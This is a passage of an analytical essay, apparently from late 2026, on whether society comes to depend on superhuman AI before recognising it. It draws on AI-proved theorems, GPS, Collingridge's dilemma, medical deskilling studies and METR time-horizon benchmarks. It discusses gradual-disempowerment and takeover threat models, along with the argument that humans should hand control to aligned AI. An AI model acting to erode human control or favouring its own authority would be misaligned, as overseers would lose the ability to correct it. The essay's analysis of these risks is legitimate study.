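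Lem's fear about simplification has held up less well. The October release included a proof that there are no Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would contradict what mathematicians expect of prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a race to simplify the proof. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with Astra, and by 5 November Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had a three-page version. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main idea, fills in the details himself and asks again when he gets stuck.

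Number theorists thus got in a month what Lem's king never got. Their three pages are short only for a reader who already knows the classical theory, but many people know it. The egg cell's encyclopedia is likewise readable only for a biologist.

Sometimes a simpler version does lose something, as Lem predicted. The Komlós conjecture is that, given any collection of vectors of length at most 1, one can add some and subtract the others so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed constant, whatever the dimension. The first proof, apparently the work of an AI agent called Odin, was highly technical. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) explains that much of that proof's machinery is needed only to get the best constant. The simplified argument still proves the conjecture but is less precise about the constant. Whether such a loss matters depends on what people want the theory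 for, and it might matter more in a theory of the economy.

### Five pages on invariant subspaces

Some machine results are short from the start. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay still, so the axis is a smaller space that the rotation maps into itself. The problem was whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions.

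One example is the rule that moves every number in an infinite list one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. It fixes no direction, but it turns lists that begin with 0 into other lists that begin with 0, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every linear rule on a Hilbert space (a space with both lengths and angles) that stretches no vector by more than a fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, the zero vector and the whole space. Claude constructed a rule that has no others.

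A day later, Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that a machine check had succeeded and that the scientific community had yet to respond. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), dated 6 December, independent auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. Per Enflo had already found a counterexample in the 1970s for a broader class of spaces that need not have angles, so a proof about those would have added nothing new.

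People understood this result from the beginning, at least step by step, because Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument before they posted it. The argument is five pages long, and a specialist can read it in a day. Yet a counterexample explains less than a general theory would. This one shows that one rule has no invariant subspace. Mathematicians have long known that large classes of rules do have one, and they still have to work out where the boundary lies. That question isn't too large for a human mind, but the machine didn't answer it.

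### The Fields medallists' objection

Leading mathematicians had complained about this kind of gap before either result appeared. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark.

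Their reason is that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, as 凤凰网's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) explains in detail. People usually had to find a new idea to solve a famous problem. Other mathematicians then explained and simplified it, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it. A machine can supply the answer without anyone going through that process. The signatories also worried that hurried announcements leave no time to identify what is new or to credit earlier work. They said that young mathematicians develop their abilities by working on problems themselves.

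Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that these objections "will not age well". He pointed out that the classification of finite simple groups is already more than any one person can fully absorb, and suggested that a "village" of mathematicians might interpret AI proofs in the same way. His employer competes in this field, but his argument is sound within limits. The race to simplify the Landau-Siegel proof looks much like the collective work he described.

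The medallists have the stronger argument on speed, though. The mathematicians who wrote the classification spent decades on it, so a community that understood each part developed along with the proof. OpenAI released work on 372 groups of problems in one day, and Xie's survey covered about a tenth of them. If machines keep producing results faster than people can explain them, the community will comprehend a smaller share of mathematics, even if it could comprehend any given proof. Having AI write the explanations would help with the backlog, but people would still need to read each one.

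Human comprehension has never guaranteed correctness, either. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, had AI agents translate a proof into Lean under human supervision. The theorem supports a well-known result about what a verifier can check by questioning provers who share quantum entanglement. The agents wrote 126,367 lines in 63 days, and the work corrected several conditions and error bounds in the published proof. Specialists had understood the main idea well enough to build on it but had still got some details wrong.

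The declaration shows that a lack of comprehension need not delay recognition. Its signatories are among the people best placed to deny that machines can solve major problems, yet they said plainly that machines can. They complained that the solutions were arriving without enough understanding.

### Using a result that nobody understands

A society can use a theorem that it knows to be true but can't explain. The theorem can serve as a premise, since whatever follows from a true statement is also true. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), a paper on splitting a network, cited OpenAI's Unique Games theorem in the month of its release. The theorem also gives engineers a reason to stop looking for a fast method that always beats 87.8%, unless they expect to prove that every problem in NP is easy. Both uses require understanding what the theorem states,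 but not why it holds.

Some proofs show that something exists without showing how to construct it. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and the best earlier methods needed about n^2.37. Another proof in OpenAI's release lowers the exponent to 2.25 but, as Xie notes, doesn't give an algorithm, so programmers now know that a faster method exists but still can't run it.

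Understanding a result also lets people extend it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Patients had already benefited from the drug, but the discovery helped explain why small doses prevent blood clots and gave chemists a target for new drugs.

Comprehension matters most when conditions change. Unlike a theorem, a policy that has worked for years can then fail. Suppose a machine has set the fishing quotas for a sea for 20 years and stocks have grown throughout. Then the water warms and a new predator arrives. Biologists who know why the quotas worked can check which of the reasons still apply. If they know only that the quotas worked, all they have is a 20-year record from conditions that no longer hold, so they have to ask the machine for new quotas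 and wait to see whether the fish survive.

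## Whether dependence comes before recognition

The late-recognition view is right only if machines become indispensable before decision-makers recognise that they are superhuman. People can also depend on a machine that isn't superhuman. Biologists who have to ask a machine for next year's fishing quotas depend on it, even if it was never better at the job than they once were. Several recent cases show how quickly people can come to rely on AI, but it is much harder to find a case in which they relied on a superhuman machine without knowing how good it was.

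### How a technology becomes indispensable

The American satellite system GPS took about thirty years to go from a military project to something that rich countries can hardly do without. This happened partly because people let older skills and alternatives lapse. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, and the US government switched off Loran-C, a network of land-based radio beacons, in 2010. Engineers also built other systems on top of GPS. Phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges set their clocks by the signal from the atomic clocks on its satellites, so a failure would disrupt services unrelated to navigation. Competition pushed companies to adopt GPS too, because a delivery company that kept its paper maps would have been slower than its rivals. In 2019 economists at RTI International, a research institute, estimated that losing GPS would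 cost the United States about $1 billion a day.

The loss from giving up a technology includes both its advantage over the alternative and any decline in the alternative since people stopped using it. Only the advantage depends on how good the technology is. Suppose a tax office has 100 auditors and buys a program that does the work of 105. Switching it off in the first week would cut the office's output by about 5%. But if 8% of the auditors leave each year and the office replaces none of them, 61 remain after six years, and switching the program off would then cut output by 42%, even if the program had not improved.

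A technology can therefore become indispensable without being superior to people at any intellectual task. The electricity supply is an example. When it failed across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, trains stopped between stations and many shops could not take card payments. A technology can even become entrenched when a better one exists. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that such lock-in is often due more to coordination, sunk costs and routine than to technical superiority. One of his examples is the "gauge war" between British railways. Trains on the broader gauge had been faster in trials, but the narrower gauge had about seven times as much track, and in 1846 Parliament made it the standard for most new lines.

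Dependence on AI cannot by itself prove the late-recognition view, because dependence would also be expected under rival views. Someone who thinks people can recognise a machine's superiority from its results would expect society to adopt a machine with better results and then find it hard to give up.

Dependence can also be partly reversed. The Naval Academy brought back star navigation in 2015, when officers worried that an enemy might disable GPS. Reviving a skill is fairly easy while some people still have it.

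### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave the classic explanation of why societies act late. Early in a technology's life, people can't tell what its social effects will be, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Collingridge argued that by the time people see the need, the economy has grown around the technology and change is expensive, difficult and slow. He gave the example of an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

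Collingridge's case studies cover entrenched positions, competition, lead times and scale, all of which make a mature technology hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct efforts to control it. For example, a town whose main employer makes cars will probably vote against a law that halves the number of cars.

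AI has shorter lead times than many older technologies. A nuclear power station can take ten years to build, so a company may have ordered several more before it learns that the design is bad. AI companies release new models every few months and can correct a mistake in the next one, but the businesses that build their work around the models change more slowly.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma isn't a dilemma. One reason to agree is that people gain knowledge and lose control gradually, so there may be a period when they have enough of both. If a country needs five years to learn what a technology does to it, and the technology becomes too hard to remove after eight, the country has three years to act. If the numbers are reversed, it learns three years too late. A government can improve its chances by learning faster or by keeping alternatives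 available for longer. Collingridge preferred the second approach. He thought people would often fail to foresee harm, so he advised them to choose technologies whose mistakes would be easy to correct.

His dilemma is about a technology's effects on society, though, which are usually harder to discover than its ability. A hospital could find out within weeks that a program reads X-rays better than its best radiologists, but it might need 20 years to find out what happens to medicine when no young doctor learns to read an X-ray. The dilemma is good support for the claim that society will depend on superhuman machines before it understands the consequences, but much weaker support for the claim that it will do so before it knows they are superhuman.

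### Gradual disempowerment

Butler and Lem mostly described creeping dependence through stories and thought experiments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a more detailed mechanism. Its starting point is that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, buying, striking and protesting, but much of that influence depends on being needed. A strike, for example, works only if someone needs the strikers' labour.

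If machines can do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, competition pushes organisations to use them, and organisations have less reason to look after people. Losses in one system then spread to others. For example, a government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, like some governments that now rely on oil money. It may rewrite the law to suit those companies, which can use their profits to fill the media with material that makes the change seem natural. All of this can happen without any machine seeking power or anyone deciding to give it up.

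People might still work alongside the machines for some time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people who work alone will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents that work by themselves. If these teams win because they are faster, but the assistants pull their work away from what people value, a growing amount of important work will reflect the wrong values even though it has a human's name on it.

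In this scenario, employers hand work to machines because they know the machines do it better, so recognition in each field may well come before dependence. But people fail to notice how much influence they have lost in total. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same danger in armed forces, where human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until people have ceded their authority. It suggests tracking military systems over long periods and using forecasting to detect the trend earlier. This would require an agreed measure of human control, and researchers still lack a clear definition of gradual disempowerment.

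*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main published reply, accepts much of the analysis but doubts the conclusion. People would stop earning wages, but some would still receive income from capital they owned. If the machines earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films, news and friends to pay for, even if machines supplied all of them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose power because of their policies. The essay considers a concentration of power in very few people, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that does not do what people intend), about ten times more likely than all people losing power to well-aligned machines.

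This is a convincing objection to the idea that everyone would lose power. It is less reassuring for people who own no shares, since the essay itself predicts a great concentration of economic power. Taxing the machines helps these people only if the government still has a reason to share the money.

According to the essay, people might notice a sudden takeover only when they could no longer stop it, but they can learn about a gradual process while it is happening and could use powerful AI to help them respond. Collingridge would have answered that people lose control while they learn. Which view is right depends on how fast people learn and how fast they lose control, as it did for the country with five years to learn and eight to act.

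*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how society could fail to learn, in a scenario meant to be as plausible as possible. Many people prefer AI products that play down the long-term danger. They take warnings as an attack on their status and ignore careful studies of how misleading those products are. People who want honest advice are slower to use AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Recognition would then fail even though the evidence was available to anyone who wanted it.

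Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into powerlessness without a fight, and he faults Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that speeds up the process but none that slows it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers won rules on AI after a strike in 2023. People respond to what they believe about a machine, whether or not it is true. Jedlička therefore expects a "social singularity", a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, possibly before such AI exists. In that case R would come before S, the date when machines surpass people. His historical cases are mixed evidence that resistance would change the outcome, because the machine-breakers lost, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived.

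### What happens when doctors lose their AI

If people's skills lapse while they use AI, they should do worse without it than they did before they had it. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of this in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Four Polish centres had introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it on only some dates. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the software arrived and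 in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) sets out the study's limits. The main one is that the study compared two periods instead of two randomly chosen groups, so something other than AI may have changed between them. The patients did differ, but one difference makes the fall in the detection rate harder to explain away. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the rate slightly because men have adenomas more often than women. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect the result considerably. The average number of adenomas per procedure also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could account for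 that.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of skill loss from medical AI. A Norwegian trial has since tested the same idea, with a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

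| Share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group, so the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a further study by Okumura and colleagues, also presents the evidence as reassuring.

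The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish one, because its confidence interval is wide enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in finding them. So skills may lapse within months in some settings, but nobody yet knows how often.

Even in the Polish result, the software is far from indispensable. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. A hospital that gave up the software might lose that 8-point advantage and, in the worst case, another 6 points from lapsed skills. Some patients would develop cancers that doctors could have prevented, but the hospital could still do colonoscopies. Doctors in Zhou's own unit at Stanford measured what one such device could do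 before deciding whether to rely on it. They tried it for three months, saw no significant difference (40.1% with AI, 41.8% without) and did not continue with it.

### Attachment to a weaker model

OpenAI learned in August 2025 that people can depend on a machine for reasons other than its ability. When it released GPT-5, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes saying that GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers within days. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

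These users refused to give up a model that its maker considered inferior, so their attachment is poor evidence that people come to depend on machines because the machines surpass them. It does show that a company may find it hard to withdraw a product even when it has a more capable replacement and fully controls the servers.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o only delayed its retirement. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model. It said that it had improved the personality of newer models in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again shortly before the retirement date of 13 February. This time OpenAI kept to its plan. Five months of warmer replacements had made the loss small enough for the company to accept, though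 perhaps not for all of the model's users.

### Code and Chinese models

The companies that build AI may depend on it more than anyone else. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the share at his company was about 90%. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

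The share of code that AI writes is only a rough measure of dependence, because engineers who lost their AI would go back to writing code themselves. If AI lets a team finish twice as much work, losing it would halve the team's output, whether the AI had been writing 60% of the lines or 95%. A laboratory might still be unable to accept that loss while its rivals kept using AI. But the late-recognition view does not fit these companies well, because they test their own models constantly and their staff are among the first to know when a model becomes better than they are at something.

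Companies in other industries have come to use Chinese models, mostly because of the price. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee of the US House of Representatives found that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, increasingly use Chinese models that anyone can download and adapt. The committees said companies use them because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. An Airbnb assistant that runs on Alibaba's Qwen handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

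The two chairmen, both Republicans, compared this with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which the government is spending $5 billion to "rip and replace". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises their warning as saying that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, the chairmen use such terms for the general pattern that Huawei followed, but they write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". They add that the models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

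A company that needs three months, rather than years, to replace its AI model is inconvenienced, but the model isn't indispensable to it. The company would probably switch to another AI model, so it would depend on AI in general no less than before.

The history of Huawei also counts against the view that late recognition causes late action. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the company's equipment was a threat. Small and rural phone companies had this information but went on buying the equipment because it was affordable and it worked. As the chairmen put it, "the warning came early", and the response came far too late.

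### Cases in which people held back

In some recent cases, people have also recognised what AI could do, or worried about it, and acted before they depended on it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company instead gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic therefore recognised the model's ability before it was in general use, in a field where mistakes could do serious harm.

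Early recognition was easier in this case because hacking is a checkable task: an attack either gets into a test system or doesn't. One company could also make the decision without first convincing a legislature or an industry. The restriction did not last long. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks at a comparable level. Early recognition gave defenders five months to repair their software, but it didn't keep the ability out of circulation.

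That same September, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI. New York City banned its use by students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. ChatGPT had been out for nearly four years, and a great many students already used it. The districts could still restrict AI because they had kept what they needed to teach without it, including teachers and textbooks. In schools, then, D had not passed. But neither restriction shows that officials considered AI superhuman. Schools may ban a tool because it does students' work for them, as when teachers ban calculators from some arithmetic lessons. The restrictions also don't stop students from using AI at home.

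In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent machines. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

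Butler's scholar predicted that bondage would arrive noiselessly, but this argument was loud and took place before any machine was generally superhuman. It is evidence against the idea that nobody will raise the question in time. It is weaker evidence that anyone will act, because none of the companies gave up a use of AI as a result. Amodei's distinction could also be hard to maintain. A finance ministry might let a machine forecast revenue, then draft the budget, then estimate how each amendment would affect growth. Each of these is a task, but a minister who can't check any of them will have little left to decide, as Lem pointed out about his human controllers.

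### Whether recognition would lead to withdrawal

If recognition comes first, people might adopt the machine faster, since its superiority is the best reason to use it. A patient who learns that a program diagnoses her disease better than any doctor will probably ask for the program. In the case of the tax office, recognition raises everyone's estimate of the program's advantage, so they expect to lose more by giving it up. Early recognition could therefore bring D forward.

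People are more likely to give up a useful technology when they recognise that it is dangerous, which is different from recognising that it is superior. It also helps to have a substitute. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and later to end it. By then industry expected to be able to use other gases for the same job, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. If a machine is better than every person at a task, the only substitutes are another machine or worse work. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had GPT-5.2 to offer, and Airbnb could presumably replace Qwen with an American model. A society that wanted to stop depending on any superhuman machines would have to give up the improvements they had made, such as better medicine or faster research.

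Competition can stop companies from giving up a machine even when everyone recognises the danger. Suppose two shipping companies both use a machine to plan their routes, know how capable and how dangerous it is, and earn 10 million a year each. If both went back to human planners, they would avoid some rare but very expensive failures and earn 12 million each. If only one went back, it would lose customers and earn 2 million, while its rival earned 15 million. Whatever the rival does, each company earns more in that year by using the machine, so both keep it, even though both would earn more if neither used it.

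Two rival companies could keep an agreement to use human planners if they face the same choice every year. A company that breaks the agreement gains 3 million in the first year, but loses 2 million in every later year once its rival has gone back to the machine too. Keeping the agreement pays if the company values each year's profit at least 60% as much as the previous year's. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about coordination because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they will deal with each other many times. But each side has to be able to see whether the other has broken the agreement, which is fairly easy if the agreement covers ships and much harder if it covers software that a rival army could run in secret. In a market with hundreds of companies, a law that binds all of them is more promising than relying on them to trust each other.

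The same essay questions whether withdrawal should be the goal. It argues that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish and often incompetent humans, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be "a grave mistake". A society that agreed could still benefit from recognising the machines' superiority early, because it could choose what to hand over and on what terms. It could also pay to keep the ability to take control back. If the tax office had replaced every auditor who left, and had the replacements do some audits without the program each month, it would have paid their salaries for six years. Switching the program off would then still have reduced its output by about 5%, instead of 42%.

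## Whether tests would give warning in time

A tax office can keep its auditors in practice only if someone decides to pay for this before they have all left. The decision is easier if the office knows how good its program is becoming, and testing is the obvious way to find out. But a test can't reveal that a machine is superhuman unless it includes problems that only a superhuman machine could solve. To affect the choice to depend on a machine, the results must also reach decision-makers before D, the date when machines become indispensable.

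### Tests that run out of questions

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark stops being informative when models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking, and had near-perfect scores in mathematics and puzzle games. No later model can beat 100%, so ExploitBench can't show whether the next one is slightly or vastly better at hacking.

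Testers can write harder problems, but people with enough skill and time have to grade the answers to open-ended tasks. If an expert takes a day to assess a research plan that a model wrote in ten minutes, grading 500 plans will take two working years.

Benchmark scores also lack a natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A rise from 40% to 50% may take a much smaller improvement than a rise from 85% to 95%, or a much larger one. This makes it hard to predict when a model will reach a given level. The lack of a unit matters less for recognising that a machine has overtaken people, which requires knowing only which of the two is better.

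### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses an easily understood measure of ability called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4)). It then has each model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

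chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them, since models usually finish several times faster. A model also doesn't have even odds on every task near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

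The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. Over that period it doubled about every seven months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, had reached about a work week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 50 weeks in about 20 months.

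### Why the strongest models are the hardest to measure

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 it was running out of the harder ones. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals nearly 11 months of progress, so the result did not show whether the model was on trend or well ahead of it.

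METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long ones. In February METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. By March the results depended heavily on how analysts processed them. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

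Errors of this size have little effect on dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. METR had averaged only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

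Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can complete are also harder to achieve than others, which the trend doesn't account for. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. People who extrapolate from progress in the shorter range will expect later progress too soon.

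*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added much longer tasks, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR can hardly avoid estimating, because timing a person on a year-long project takes a year, and at the current pace the horizon would grow tenfold in that time.

More basically, the time horizon doesn't compare models with the best humans. METR describes its human times as those of someone new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor. A model with a one-week horizon still fails half the week-long tasks, and even a very long horizon wouldn't by itself show that the model had surpassed the best engineer. To find S, the date when machines surpass people, testers would have to give the same tasks to the best people in the field.

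### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included tasks that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and the staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR had too few such tasks to establish a reliable trend yet.

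Staff can judge a model's evaluation designs because they design evaluations themselves and know what they need. If the model's designs became much better than theirs, staff might have to use one for months to find out how good it was.

Models also do worse on employers' real work than on METR's earlier tasks, as Hong's tests at Epoch AI would suggest. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the horizon for this work at roughly three hours, less than a tenth of a work week.

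The investor and author Ramez Naam found a larger gap when he used a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If real work followed the benchmark at the same pace, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. But Naam found that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. One objection is that staff may give models some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

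A test that machines pass before they can do the equivalent real work gives people time to prepare, but it can also lead them to trust such tests less. A minister who hears that machines can do a week of an engineer's work, and then watches one fail a three-hour job, may ignore the next result.

### The Einstein test

A single achievement might be more convincing than a trend if it was impressive enough. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose giving an AI only the knowledge of an earlier time and asking it to reproduce a later breakthrough. Their main example is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The test has six steps:

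1. Developers specify their AI and how they will train it, and a committee checks the plan for bias towards a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals the breakthrough. The developers may not adapt the AI to suit it.
3. The committee supplies all the data available before the breakthrough and nothing from afterwards.
4. The AI trains on this material, and the committee verifies that nobody steers it.
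5. The AI receives problems that were unsolved at the time, such as the behaviour of light, in words that don't hint at the answer or even imply that one exists.
6. A separate team supplies the results of any experiments the AI requests, if people could have done them at the time and the cost is reasonable.

The AI passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent to the original or includes it. It fails if its answer is wrong or incomplete, or if it gives up. Benrimoh and colleagues chose physics and mathematics because experts can check whether two theories in these fields are equivalent. They excluded discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin. Systems that passed would then train on everything known today and attempt unsolved problems.

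Passing the test would be strong evidence only if the machine received no hints. A committee that knows about relativity could give a hint just by selecting the puzzles of 1900 that turned out to matter. Physicists at the time had many others to choose from, and part of Einstein's achievement was choosing well. The committee would also have to remove every later footnote and editor's preface, because one sentence about curved space could spoil the test.

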